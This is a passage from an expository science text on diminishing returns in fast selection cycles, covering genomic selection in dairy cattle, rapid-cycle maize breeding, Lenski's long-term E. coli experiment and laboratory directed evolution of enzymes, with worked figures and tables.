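| Breed | Gain per year, 2001–2005 | Gain per year, 2006–2010 | Gain per year, 2011–2016 | Factor from shorter intervals | Factor from larger selection differentials |
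|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | $27 | $40 | $87 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Jersey | $24 | $32 | $58 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Brown Swiss | $16 | $23 | $28 | 1.17 | 1.04 |

In Holsteins, shorter generation intervals alone would have raised the yearly gain by 41%, and larger selection differentials contributed slightly more. Wiggans and colleagues attribute the doubling of yearly gain mainly to a halved interval, but this explanation is more accurate for the parents of marketed bulls than for the whole population. The interval for sires of bulls fell from 6.6 to 3.1 years, while the interval for sires of cows fell only from 6.7 to 5.3 years and the interval for dams of cows hardly changed.

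Schaeffer's forecast of a doubling was roughly right, but partly for different reasons. Generation intervals fell less than Schaeffer had assumed, and selection became more effective.

The selection differential combines intensity, accuracy and genetic variation, and these data cannot fully separate the three. Accuracy fell for bulls, from about 0.92 for a milk evaluation based on a progeny test to 0.85 for one based on DNA. But the interval for sires of bulls also fell, from 6.6 to 3.1 years, so with the other terms constant, the yearly response would still nearly double, by a factor of (0.85 / 0.92) × (6.6 / 3.1). For cows, accuracy generally rose, because a DNA prediction is usually more reliable than a cow's own milk records. This is consistent with the differentials, which rose most for dams of bulls, by 82%. Intensity probably rose too, since breeders could test far more calves by DNA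 than they could afford to test through daughters.

Genomic selection explains only part of the increase. The Holstein selection differential had already grown by 47% between 2001–2005 and 2006–2010, when few parents had DNA evaluations. Brown Swiss cattle provide a rough comparison group, because they made up only 1.7% of genotyped animals and their breeders shortened generation intervals much less. Their yearly gain rose by 22%, while the Holsteins' more than doubled. The breeds differ in other ways, including population size, but the contrast makes it hard to attribute the Holstein increase to a general trend in dairy breeding.

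The four-group calculation also assumes a closed population, as Guinan (2021) points out in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*. It therefore describes the elite herds that supply breeding bulls better than the commercial farms that buy the bulls' semen, and it overstates progress on those farms.

In French dairy cattle, shortening the generation interval did not always raise yearly genetic gain proportionately. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls born in 2005–2010 with bulls born in 2012–2015. In Holsteins, the interval halved but yearly gain rose by only 33%, so gain per generation fell by about a third. Gain per generation fell by only about a tenth in the Normande, where the interval shrank by a factor of 1.9 and yearly gain rose by 71%, and in the Montbéliarde, where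 the figures were 1.7 and 50%. Lower accuracy for young bulls would explain a loss of roughly a tenth, but not the much larger loss in Holsteins. The exact percentages are uncertain because the later period covers only four birth years.

### What limits the faster loop

A bull cannot supply semen until it is about a year old, and a cow's pregnancy lasts nine months, so a bull's first calves arrive when it is about 1.75 years old, the figure Schaeffer used. By 2014 the parents of marketed US bulls were close to this minimum, and most of the dams were heifers that had never calved. Cole thinks generation intervals are unlikely to fall further without advanced laboratory methods. Very young bulls also produce less semen, and its quality is lower, so breeding companies must keep more of them. Once the interval reaches its minimum, the herd keeps improving at the faster rate, but any further acceleration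 has to come from accuracy, selection intensity or genetic variation.

Breeders must keep updating genomic predictions to keep them accurate. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, which gradually separates markers from the genes whose effects they track. Each new generation of calves is also less closely related to the reference population. Pryce and Daetwyler cite simulations in which accuracy fell when breeders did not re-estimate the marker effects, and others in which reliability was lower because the reference population consisted of grandsires and older relatives. The size of the loss depends on the population. If accuracy fell by a tenth with each generation, five generations without new measurements would reduce the response per generation by about 40%.

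Genomic selection therefore still depends on milk recording. Breeders can now use a calf as a parent without waiting years for its daughters' milk records, and later use those records to improve predictions for other calves. Wiggans and colleagues note that good predictions have made milk recording less valuable to farmers, and that a decline in recording could eventually make the predictions less accurate. Cole reports that ongoing data collection has proved essential, after an early debate about whether breeders could cut its cost.

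Inbreeding sets a different kind of limit. An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the probability that its two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in a common ancestor. As inbreeding rises, the population loses additive genetic variance, and harmful recessive genes take effect more often. If inbreeding rises by 0.6 percentage points per generation, it rises by 0.1 points a year with a six-year generation interval and 0.2 points a year with a three-year one. A shorter interval therefore speeds up the loss of variation even if the increase in inbreeding per generation stays the same.

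Simulations of schemes that relied entirely on young bulls often showed more inbreeding per generation than progeny testing did, although geneticists had hoped that DNA would lower it. They had hoped so because DNA predictions identify the best of several full brothers, whereas parent averages are the same for all of them, so a breeder who selects on parent averages tends to keep whole families. But progeny tests had also distinguished brothers, and more accurately than DNA predictions did.

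In French Holsteins, Doublet and colleagues found that pedigree inbreeding rose by 0.088 points a year (0.46 per generation) before genomic selection and by 0.49 points a year (1.39 per generation) after it. The yearly rate increased nearly sixfold because the rise per generation grew by a factor of 3.0 and generations became shorter, which added a factor of 1.8. They suspect heavy use of a few elite bulls. Rapid cycles do not make a large rise inevitable, since inbreeding did not rise significantly faster in the Montbéliarde by either pedigree or DNA, and in the Normande it did so only by pedigree. In North America, average inbreeding measured from DNA rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*.

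Inbreeding rises by about 1/(2*N*) per generation, where *N* is the effective population size, so these rates imply that *N* for French Holsteins fell from about 109 to 36. Robertson's halfway point, at 1.4*N* generations, would move from roughly 800 years away to 140, because the effective population is smaller and the generations are shorter. The calculation assumes constant rates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the dates.

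Breeders can slow the loss by limiting how closely related the selected parents are, a method called optimum contribution selection. In simulations that Pryce and Daetwyler review, limits based on pedigrees allowed up to three times as much inbreeding, measured in the DNA, as limits based on genetic markers.

### Attempts at still shorter cycles

If puberty sets the minimum interval, collecting eggs before puberty could shorten it. Breeding companies routinely take eggs from elite heifers aged six to eight months and fertilise them in the laboratory. *In Vitro Production of Embryos from Prepubertal Holstein Cattle* describes the same approach for two-month-old buffalo calves. The calves' offspring would be born when their mothers were about one year old, up to two years earlier than usual.

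Kasinathan, Wei and colleagues (2015), in *Acceleration of genetic gain in cattle by reduction of generation interval*, moved selection to before birth. They fertilised eggs from elite Jersey cows, placed several embryos in each surrogate and recovered them after 21 to 23 days, when each was large enough to yield a line of living cells. They read the DNA of the cell lines and cloned the one with the best predicted merit. Sixteen surrogates received a cloned embryo, eleven became pregnant and seven gave birth. Five of the calves were healthy, and the other two died within days.

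Kasinathan and colleagues, most of whom worked for the cattle-reproduction company Trans Ova Genetics, estimate that the method shortens the generation interval by about seven months. Cutting a 2.5-year interval by seven months would raise the yearly gain by 30% if nothing else changed. But the experiment covered only one round of selection and did not measure gain over repeated cycles. The cloned calf must still mature before it can reproduce.

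*Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* proposes a more radical change that would remove live animals from most of the breeding cycle. Breeders would derive eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, create new embryos from them, select the best by DNA and repeat. Each generation would take about two months instead of 2.5 years, so the calculated gain per year is 15 times as high, provided the other terms of the breeder's equation stay constant. Keeping them constant would be hard, because six generations would pass each year without producing milk records, and the predictions would lose accuracy while breeders waited for data. At the recent French rate per generation, inbreeding would rise by about 8 percentage points a year. *Development of a procedure for isolation, identification and quality assessment* reports that the production of working eggs and sperm from such cells was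 still experimental in 2025.

Plant breeders have run several cycles of selection on predictions alone. In *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population*, Zhang, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2017) began with 18 elite inbred lines. They selected on field performance at several locations in the first cycle and on DNA in the next three, with no field tests in between. *Genetic gains with rapid‐cycle genomic selection for combined drought and waterlogging tolerance* reports that grain yield rose by 0.100 tonnes per hectare per year from the first cycle to the fourth. The predictions therefore stayed useful for at least part of that run, but an average over three cycles cannot show whether the last one contributed less than the first.

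Other maize trials support this. *Beat the stress* found that rapid cycling raised yields by an average of 0.086 tonnes per hectare per cycle in eight populations in eastern Africa. Hybrids from the third cycle yielded 7.3% more under drought than hybrids from conventional breeding. *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces* (Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues, 2025) found that rapid cycling in landraces, the traditional varieties that farmers maintain, was especially efficient when breeders retrained the prediction model and selected for several traits at once.

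### How selection for milk reduced fertility

Faster selection also accelerates changes that breeders do not intend. When the same genes affect two traits, or when genes for each tend to be inherited together, selection on one trait also changes the other, which geneticists call a correlated response. The size of this response depends on the genetic correlation, which measures how closely the two traits' genetic merits vary together. With a correlation of −0.3, for example, selection that raises milk yield by one additive genetic standard deviation lowers fertility by 0.3 of its own. If breeders double the yearly gain in milk and do nothing about fertility, fertility falls twice as fast.

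Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of US Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow, while the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*. Feed and farm management also changed over those years, so the national trend alone cannot establish a genetic cause. But since 1964, researchers at the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line and a line selected for milk under the same conditions. The selected line followed the national trend in both traits, while the unselected line did not change in either.

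The decline in fertility slowed after 1994, when US evaluations began to include the length of a cow's productive life, which depends partly on whether it conceives again. Fertility began to recover in the early 2000s, once breeders could select directly for daughter pregnancy rate, and milk yield kept rising. Both could improve because the genetic correlation between them, though negative, is far from perfect. Some bulls have daughters that are good at both, and these bulls rank higher on an index such as net merit, although selecting on the index makes progress in milk alone somewhat slower. Genomic selection then accelerated the recovery, because DNA predictions help most with traits like fertility that have low heritability.

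## Bacteria evolving in Lenski's laboratory since 1988

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski filled twelve flasks with bacteria from a single harmless strain of *Escherichia coli* and let them evolve. His populations started with almost no genetic variation, whereas maize and dairy breeders had plenty to begin with. The bacteria reproduce by dividing, so nearly all later variation had to come from new mutations.

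Lenski describes the daily routine in *Introduction to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE)*. Researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, a dilute glucose solution. The cells multiply 100-fold within hours, use up the glucose and stop dividing until the next transfer. That increase takes about 6.6 doublings, each counted as one generation. Cells that start dividing sooner or grow faster take more of the glucose, so they leave more descendants in the next day's 1% without researchers selecting them.

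Faster growth makes the cells run out of glucose earlier in the day but does not shorten the cycle. Because the number of generations per day and the environment are both fixed, any slowdown in improvement must come from the bacteria themselves.

Every 500 generations, researchers freeze samples that they can later revive, which allows them to grow evolved bacteria and their ancestor in the same flask. A harmless genetic marker gives the two competitors' colonies different colours, so researchers can count each type before and after. Fitness is the ratio of their growth:

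$$w=\frac{\ln(\text{fold increase of the evolved bacteria})}{\ln(\text{fold increase of the ancestor})}$$

If the ancestor multiplies 54-fold in a day and the evolved bacteria 146-fold, *w* is 4.98 / 3.99 = 1.25. If the two start in equal numbers, the evolved bacteria would make up 73% of the cells in the flask by the next transfer. *The stagnation paradox* points out that, despite their higher *w*, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

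The experiment is still running. Jeffrey Barrick reports in *Return of the coli* (2025) that it resumed at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after three years in Texas. The laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace, the bacteria would reach about 85,000 generations in early December 2026.

### A curve without a ceiling

Lenski had expected fitness to approach an upper limit in such a simple, constant environment. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, tested this by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted values, with *t* as the number of generations:

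$$\text{hyperbola:}\quad w=1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431}$$

$$\text{power law:}\quad w=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}$$

Both curves flatten with time. The hyperbola has a ceiling at a fitness of about 1.70 and completes half of its total gain by generation 4,431. The power law has no ceiling, but once *t* is large, each doubling of the number of generations multiplies fitness by only about 1.07. Fitness would reach 2 after about 286,000 generations, some 118 years after the start.

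The table shows what each formula gives for successive blocks of 10,000 generations.

| Generations | Power law: fitness at end | Power law: gain in block | Hyperbola: fitness at end | Hyperbola: gain in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | 1.457 | 45.7% | 1.486 | 48.6% |
| 10,000–20,000 | 1.555 | 6.7% | 1.574 | 5.9% |
| 20,000–30,000 | 1.615 | 3.9% | 1.611 | 2.3% |
| 30,000–40,000 | 1.660 | 2.8% | 1.631 | 1.3% |
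| 40,000–50,000 | 1.695 | 2.1% | 1.644 | 0.8% |
| 50,000–60,000 | 1.725 | 1.7% | 1.653 | 0.5% |

Under the power law, fitness rose by 45.7% in the first block and by 2.1% in the fifth. In units of the ancestor's fitness, the gain per block fell by a factor of 13, from 0.457 to 0.035.

The power law and the hyperbola differ little early on, so their forecasts are more informative than their fit. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately and the hyperbola underestimated it. Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new data from more than 1,100 competitions between samples from nine populations and a strain from generation 40,000. Using a closely matched opponent makes small differences easier to measure. Fitness rose in all nine populations between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The overall gain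 was 5.1%, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the hyperbola.

This record is much better than that of the maize forecasters, most of whose predictions failed. Averaging several populations in a constant environment removes much of the chance variation that affects a single line in an Illinois field.

The result is strong evidence against this hyperbola but weaker evidence against ceilings in general, because a curve that levelled off much later could look the same over 60,000 generations. The difference in fit is also small. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, refitted the 2013 data using fitness per generation and fitness per daily growth cycle. The power law fitted better on both measures, but for fitness per generation it explained 70.1% of the variation among individual measurements, against 68.2%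 for the hyperbola. The frozen samples allow a longer test. From generation 60,000 to 82,500, the power law predicts a further gain of 3.1% and the hyperbola 0.8%.

### Why the gains shrink

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski also showed that a power law can arise from two processes already known in these bacteria. One is diminishing-returns epistasis, in which a beneficial mutation helps fitter bacteria less. For example, the ancestor took about an hour to start growing after each transfer, and a mutation that shortens this delay is worth less to a strain that already starts promptly. Researchers had earlier examined the first five mutations to take over one population and found that their benefits declined as the fitness of the background strain rose.

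The other process is clonal interference, in which lineages with different beneficial mutations compete. Without sex to combine them, mutations that arise in different cells stay in separate lineages, so the spread of one can eliminate another that would also have helped.

Mutations with smaller benefits also take longer to spread. One that raises fitness by 10% takes about 200 generations to spread from one cell in a million to half the population, while one that raises it by 1% takes about 2,000. A second mutation can add to the first only if it occurs in a cell that already carries the first. Gains therefore come further apart as the benefits shrink, even though the bacteria still divide 6.6 times a day.

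The model simplifies what happens in the flasks. Lenski's group had assumed that each successful lineage would drive its competitors extinct, but Mauger (2025), in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, reports that several often coexisted for long periods. One possible reason comes from *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, which tested five mutations typical of the early generations, singly and in pairs. Their benefits, which biologists had usually treated as constant, varied with how common the mutants were in the flask. Lenski and colleagues had argued that such interactions should not systematically raise fitness measured against a distant ancestor, so the long-term trend probably does not depend on them.

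### How the supply of useful mutations changed

Because these bacteria depend on new mutations, measuring their remaining variation requires measuring the effects of many possible next mutations. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* by inserting a piece of mobile DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of ancestral and evolved strains. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. The researchers grew the mutants together and used DNA sequencing to track which ones became more common.

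In one population, 6.8% of insertions were beneficial in the ancestor, 4.3% at generation 2,000 and 3.2% at generation 15,000. The share of insertions that were harmful stayed at about a fifth. A second population gave similar results.

The beneficial mutations were also mostly different each time. Of those that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped at generation 2,000, while 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. Most mutations that helped at generation 2,000 would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Couce and colleagues suggest that many mutations are redundant, because once one has switched off an unneeded process, another that disables the same process adds nothing. Each change to the genome can also make other mutations useful. Selection on maize may have exposed new variation in the same way, through interactions between genes.

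A shortage of beneficial mutations can explain only part of the slowdown. From generation 2,000 to 15,000, the share of mutations that were beneficial fell by about a quarter, but the rate of fitness gain under the fitted power law fell almost sixfold. Smaller benefits and slower spread probably account for most of the difference. However, the census mainly covers mutations that disable genes. These made up more than half of the early adaptive mutations but only about a quarter in the long run, so the supply of subtler improvements may have changed differently.

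How often a mutation arises also affects whether it succeeds. Couce and colleagues compared their census with the mutations that became common in the twelve populations. A gene's success correlated weakly with the measured benefit of disrupting it (0.26) and much more strongly with its size as a target for beneficial mutations (0.71). Clonal interference would produce this pattern, since a moderately beneficial mutation that arises often can spread before a rarer, better one appears.

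### Populations that mutated faster

Several of Lenski's populations evolved higher mutation rates, which selection for milk yield did not produce in cows. By generation 50,000, six of the twelve populations had become hypermutators, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Changing Mutation Rates*. They had acquired mutations in genes that repair DNA or break down molecules that damage it. In the hypermutators that Lenski and colleagues tested, the rate of single-letter changes in DNA had risen about 100-fold.

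A lineage with faulty DNA repair mutates more often, so it is more likely to produce the next beneficial mutation. The repair defect then spreads with that mutation, although it does not itself help a cell grow. The immediate harm is small, because most offspring still carry no new mutation. IFLScience quotes an estimate of about 1% for a 100-fold increase in the mutation rate.

The extra mutations raised fitness. Three of the nine populations in the 2015 tests were hypermutators, and they took the top three places at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. At any one of these points, chance alone would produce that result about 1% of the time. The published variation among populations, with and without the hypermutators, implies that the hypermutators' fitness was on average roughly 7% higher. Under the power law, an ordinary population would gain about as much by evolving for twice as many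 generations. A hundredfold increase in mutation rate therefore sped up adaptation by far less than a hundredfold.

The hypermutators' advantage was less clear in later generations. From generation 40,000 to 60,000, they gained 5.9% on average and the other six populations gained 4.7%, a difference well within the variation among populations. The population that gained most after generation 50,000 had a normal mutation rate. The return was modest partly because additional beneficial mutations compete with one another (clonal interference) and because most of the extra mutations are not beneficial.

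More variation did not always help. In one population, a mobile piece of DNA copied itself into many new places in the genome. This population had the lowest fitness of the nine and the smallest later gain, 2.5%. If diminishing returns depended only on current fitness, it should have had more room to improve than the others. Lenski and colleagues suspect that the insertions, which damage genes more severely than single-letter changes, left it with fewer ways to improve, but they have not shown this.

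Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, found that populations had acquired variants that lower the mutation rate as well as variants that raise it. Variants that lower the rate might become useful later because, as Couce and colleagues found in their census, the beneficial share of mutations shrinks while the harmful share stays the same.

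### A new food source

The medium also contains citrate, which Lenski's team included to help the bacteria obtain iron. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate as food under these conditions. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to eat it. Mauger reports that this gave them a nutrient that the other bacteria in the flask could not use, at a much higher concentration than their usual food. The population grew so dense that the flask became visibly cloudier.

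The bacteria's metabolism had evolved on glucose and was at first inefficient at building cell components from citrate. Selection could presumably make large gains again by correcting this, as it had in the early generations on glucose. The size of the gain cannot be placed on the same curve, because citrate use makes the standard fitness test invalid. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski excluded this population once it could use citrate, so their power law covers competition for glucose but not the discovery of a new resource.

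Barrick reports that none of the other eleven populations could use citrate by generation 80,000. The ability therefore appeared once in roughly 900,000 generations, the combined time that the twelve populations spent without it. A single event gives almost no basis for predicting when another population might gain the ability.

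## Enzymes improved by directed evolution

In directed evolution, researchers control mutation and selection, which Lenski's team leaves to the bacteria. They usually work on the gene for a single enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction.

Researchers start a round by copying a gene with a deliberately error-prone method, which produces thousands of slightly different versions. They put these into bacteria, one version per cell, and each cell grows into a colony that makes its own variant of the enzyme. They test the colonies, for example with a dye that changes colour when the enzyme works, and use the gene from the best one to start the next round. If several variants have improved, they can also use DNA shuffling, which cuts up the genes and reassembles the pieces in new combinations. This can bring together mutations from different variants, much as sexual reproduction in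 maize brings together genes from two parents.

*Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* (Tomkova, Mirossay and Sedlak, 2026) dates the first demonstration of directed evolution with an enzyme to 1993. Chen and Frances Arnold tested about 4,000 variants of subtilisin E and made it more active in conditions unlike its natural ones. Most of the helpful mutations were in loops on the enzyme's surface, away from where the reaction takes place, so a designer working from the structure might not have tried them. Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work.

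### Eighteen rounds towards a new reaction

Tokuriki, Jackson and colleagues (2012) recorded every step of a long directed evolution campaign in *Diminishing returns and tradeoffs constrain the laboratory optimization of an enzyme*. They started with a bacterial enzyme that breaks down the pesticide paraoxon very efficiently and also weakly splits an unrelated compound, 2-naphthyl hexanoate. They set out to make this weak activity the enzyme's main one.

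In each round, the researchers screened 3,000 to 5,000 colonies with a dye that turned red as the enzyme worked. They separately grew about 540 of the colonies that reddened fastest, measured their enzyme activity and retested the best 30. A variant counted as an improvement only if it was at least 1.3 times as active as the best one from the previous round.

Biochemists usually compare enzymes by catalytic efficiency:

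$$\text{catalytic efficiency}=\frac{k_{cat}}{K_M}$$

Here $k_{cat}$ is the number of molecules that one enzyme molecule converts per second when the compound it acts on is abundant, and $K_M$ is the concentration of that compound at which the enzyme reaches half that speed. An enzyme with a high efficiency works fast even when the compound is scarce. The efficiencies below are in M⁻¹ s⁻¹.

| Rounds | Mutations added | Efficiency at start | Efficiency at end | Total gain | Average gain per mutation |
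|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 420 | 450,000 | 1,100-fold | 480% |
| 5–9 | 5 | 450,000 | 3.2 million | 7-fold | 48% |
| 10–18 | 9 | 3.2 million | 14 million | 4.4-fold | 18% |

The enzyme gained one mutation per round on average, so the percentage gain per round fell as steeply as the gain per mutation, by a factor of more than 25. The average absolute gain per round rose from about 0.1 million at first to 1.2 million at the end. Percentages are more relevant here because the screen compared each variant with its parent.

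In Lenski's flasks, a mutation with a smaller benefit takes longer to spread. Tokuriki and colleagues avoided that delay by carrying the best variant straight into the next round, however small its advantage. Their progress therefore slowed because each round produced a smaller gain, not because the rounds took longer.

In round 15, many variants were highly active, but none was measurably better than the best one from round 14. The team then relaxed the selection and shuffled the genes of 190 variants that had at least 30% of the best variant's activity. Rounds 16 and 17 brought no clear improvement, but by round 18 the best variants were twice as active as the best from round 14 and carried four more mutations. As in breeding, keeping more candidates gave up some immediate gain but preserved variation that became useful later.

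The campaign eventually reached 22 rounds and 26 mutations. *Functional Trade-Offs in Promiscuous Enzymes Cannot Be Explained by Intrinsic Mutational Robustness* reports a gain of about 10,000-fold up to round 6 and only about tenfold afterwards. Researchers also evolved the enzyme back towards its original reaction. According to *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence*, activity rose more than 10,000-fold, but the gains again shrank, and after 12 rounds they could find no better variant.

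### Why later mutations added less

Only four of the 18 mutations were in the active site, the pocket where the reaction happens, and three of those four appeared in the first two rounds. The first introduced a positively charged amino acid that could help split the compound, and it raised activity 2.6-fold. But this amino acid moved between two positions, one of which blocked the entrance to the pocket. A second mutation held it in the useful position and raised activity another 160-fold.

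Several later mutations, further from the pocket, reinforced the same arrangement, so they added less. They also made the second mutation less important. Undoing it soon after it arose cut activity 160-fold, but doing so in the final enzyme cut it only fivefold.

Stability was another reason. Mutations that reshape the active site often make a protein fold less reliably, which leaves fewer working copies in each cell. In some rounds the team gave the bacteria extra chaperonin, a protein that helps others fold, so that unstable but active variants could survive. In rounds 10 to 12 they withheld the extra chaperonin and raised the temperature. Three mutations far from the active site then increased the amount of working enzyme without making each molecule more efficient.

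Five of the last nine mutations were stability repairs of this kind. If the other four produced the whole 4.4-fold gain in efficiency, they added about 45% each, close to the gain per mutation in rounds 5 to 9. Stability repairs can therefore explain why returns fell again after round 9, but not the much larger drop after round 4. Tokuriki and colleagues attribute that drop to a shortage of highly beneficial mutations, which the first few rounds seem to have used up.

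The later gains also came with a larger loss of the enzyme's original activity. Up to round 6, the new activity rose 1,600-fold while the original activity fell 28-fold. After that, the new activity rose a further 20-fold while the original fell 1,400-fold. The team never selected against the original activity, just as dairy breeders never selected for low fertility.

### Two hundred rounds in eight days

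A manual round takes days or longer because people have to make the mutated genes, put them into cells, test the results and recover the best variants. *A System for the Continuous Directed Evolution of Biomolecules* (Esvelt, Carlson and Liu, 2011) describes phage-assisted continuous evolution (PACE), a method that automates all of these steps with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria.

The phage needs a protein called pIII to infect new cells. Without it, the phage is about 100 million times less infectious. Esvelt, Carlson and Liu replaced the phage's pIII gene with the gene they wanted to evolve, and moved the pIII gene into the host bacteria, where it switches on only if the evolving protein works. Phages with a better protein make the cell produce more pIII, so more of their offspring can infect other cells.

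Fresh bacteria flow continuously through a small vessel called a lagoon, and the phages must multiply faster than the flow washes them out. Each bacterium leaves before it can divide, so mutations build up only in the phages. This lets the researchers raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold without keeping the bacteria healthy for long. At moderate flow rates, the phages go through 24 to 30 generations a day, each a round of mutation and selection.

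In their longest experiment, Esvelt and colleagues ran about 200 rounds in eight days, or 175 a week. A laboratory that needed three days for each manual round would run between two and three a week and take 600 days to complete 200 rounds. *Continuous evolution of CRISPR-associated transposases for efficient, RNA-programmed gene insertion* puts the overall acceleration at more than 100-fold.

However, a phage generation usually achieves less than a manual round. After 200 generations, the evolved genes carried at most 11 mutations that changed the protein, whereas Tokuriki's enzyme gained about one per round. At three days a round, a manual campaign would add roughly three mutations in eight days. By this measure, PACE was about four times as fast, although it ran 75 times as many rounds. The two experiments used different enzymes, and the number of mutations is only a rough guide to improvement.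 PACE also saves labour, which makes it easier to run many experiments side by side.

The experiment aimed to make T7 RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA after recognising a short DNA sequence called a promoter, recognise the promoter of a related virus, T3. The enzyme's activity on the T3 promoter was initially undetectable, meaning below 3% of its normal activity on its own promoter. It exceeded 200% after 108 hours and 600% after 192 hours. Activity therefore rose at least 67-fold in the first 108 hours but only about threefold in the next 84, even though the researchers had made the selection stricter. Two measurements are too few to establish a curve, but they suggest that diminishing returns arrive sooner in calendar time when cycles are fast.

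### What speed does not supply

Even a fast loop cannot improve an activity that is too weak for the selection to detect. In the T3 experiment, the original enzyme hardly worked on the T3 promoter, so its phages could not make enough pIII to survive. Esvelt and colleagues had to build a hybrid of the T7 and T3 promoters as a stepping stone, and they evolved the phages on it for 60 hours before switching to the T3 promoter.

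The selection must also reward the right property, since, in the field's rule quoted by Tomkova and colleagues, "you get what you screen for". In PACE, a phage can outcompete others through mutations that help it reproduce without improving the enzyme. Esvelt's team therefore let the phage adapt to the laboratory for three days before the experiment. Even so, the evolved enzymes improved more than 200-fold inside cells but at most 89-fold after purification. Some of the gain probably came from better folding or higher production inside the cell, which the selection also rewarded.

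PACE works only if the desired activity can switch on a gene in *E. coli*, and many useful reactions have no way to do this. For those, researchers have to measure the variants' activity themselves. They often replace the target compound with one that glows when the enzyme acts on it, but the enzyme may then adapt to the substitute, much as Weber's flies adapted to the wind tunnel. Reisenbauer and Arnold write in *Protein engineering* (Ai, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) that the difficulty of developing reliable tests still limits the wider use of faster screens and continuous evolution.

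Testing capacity limits how far each round can search. Tests using colonies and plates typically handle about 10,000 variants per experiment. Newer methods can test up to 100 million by enclosing each variant in a tiny droplet, which keeps the gene together with the product of its enzyme. An enzyme with 303 amino acids has 5,757 possible single mutants, about 16.5 million double mutants and 31 billion triple mutants. Colonies and plates can therefore cover all the single mutants, and droplets can cover all the doubles, but neither can cover all the triples.

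This becomes a problem when an improvement requires several mutations that do not help separately. Tokuriki's first two mutations raised activity 2.6-fold and 2.3-fold on their own, but several hundredfold together. The screen could find them one at a time because each was useful alone, but it would have rejected both if each had been slightly harmful alone.

In principle, PACE produces enough mutations to sample every single and double mutant in each generation, so it can cross some of these gaps, but wider ones remain difficult. *Enzyme engineering* points out that when a screen finds no further improvement, researchers cannot tell whether the enzyme has reached its maximum or a dead end. The twofold gain after Tokuriki's plateau was modest, but it showed that the enzyme had not reached its maximum by round 14.

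### New sources of variants

When useful variants seem to have run out, researchers can look for them elsewhere. KE59 is a computer-designed enzyme for the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction that chemists use to test enzyme design because no natural enzyme is known to have evolved for it. KE59 was too unstable to improve by directed evolution, so its developers added stabilising mutations in every round. They chose these by comparing related natural proteins and substituting the most common amino acid at each position. Sixteen rounds then raised the enzyme's efficiency more than 2,000-fold.

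The best-known record starts from another computer design, HG3. In *Precision is essential for efficient catalysis in an evolved Kemp eliminase*, Blomberg and colleagues (2013) evolved it over 17 rounds into HG3.17. The final enzyme has 17 mutations and makes the reaction 600 million times as fast as it is without a catalyst.

*Ensemble-based enzyme design can recapitulate the effects of laboratory directed evolution* (Broom, Rakotoharisoa and colleagues, 2020) lists the efficiencies that Blomberg's team measured for HG3, three intermediates and the final enzyme: 1,300, 5,400, 37,000, 70,000 and 230,000. The successive gains were 4.2-fold, 6.9-fold, 1.9-fold and 3.3-fold, so they did not shrink steadily. The largest gain came with a mutation that gave the active site a new chemical group to assist the reaction.

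Measured gains depend heavily on the laboratory. Blomberg measured a total gain of about 180-fold, while Broom and colleagues measured 860-fold for the same two enzymes. Comparisons of fold gains between campaigns are therefore only approximate. Broom's team also put eight of the 17 mutations into HG3 and obtained 82% of the final enzyme's efficiency. The other nine added little to the final enzyme, although some may have been needed at earlier stages of its evolution.

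Patsch, Schwander and colleagues (2024), in *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, repeated the campaign with fewer bad variants. Before each round, they used software to predict how every possible single mutation would affect stability. They tested all mutations in and around the active site, but elsewhere they mostly tested only those predicted to be stabilising. This left about 1,800 variants to test per round. They then combined the best mutations and tested the combinations.

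Five rounds raised activity more than 450-fold, slightly more than the 17 rounds had achieved when measured the same way. The gains in successive rounds were 3.4-fold, 1.5-fold, 13.3-fold, 1.4-fold and 5.0-fold, with no clear decline. The final enzyme, HG3.R5, has 16 mutations, about three per round instead of one. Much of the time saved therefore came from combining several improvements in each cycle.

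HG3.R5 and HG3.17 share only one mutation. When Patsch and colleagues combined the two sets of mutations, the resulting enzymes had 2% to 3% of the efficiency of the originals. A campaign that has reached one of these solutions would probably have to make the enzyme much worse before it could reach the other.

### Enzymes designed by computer

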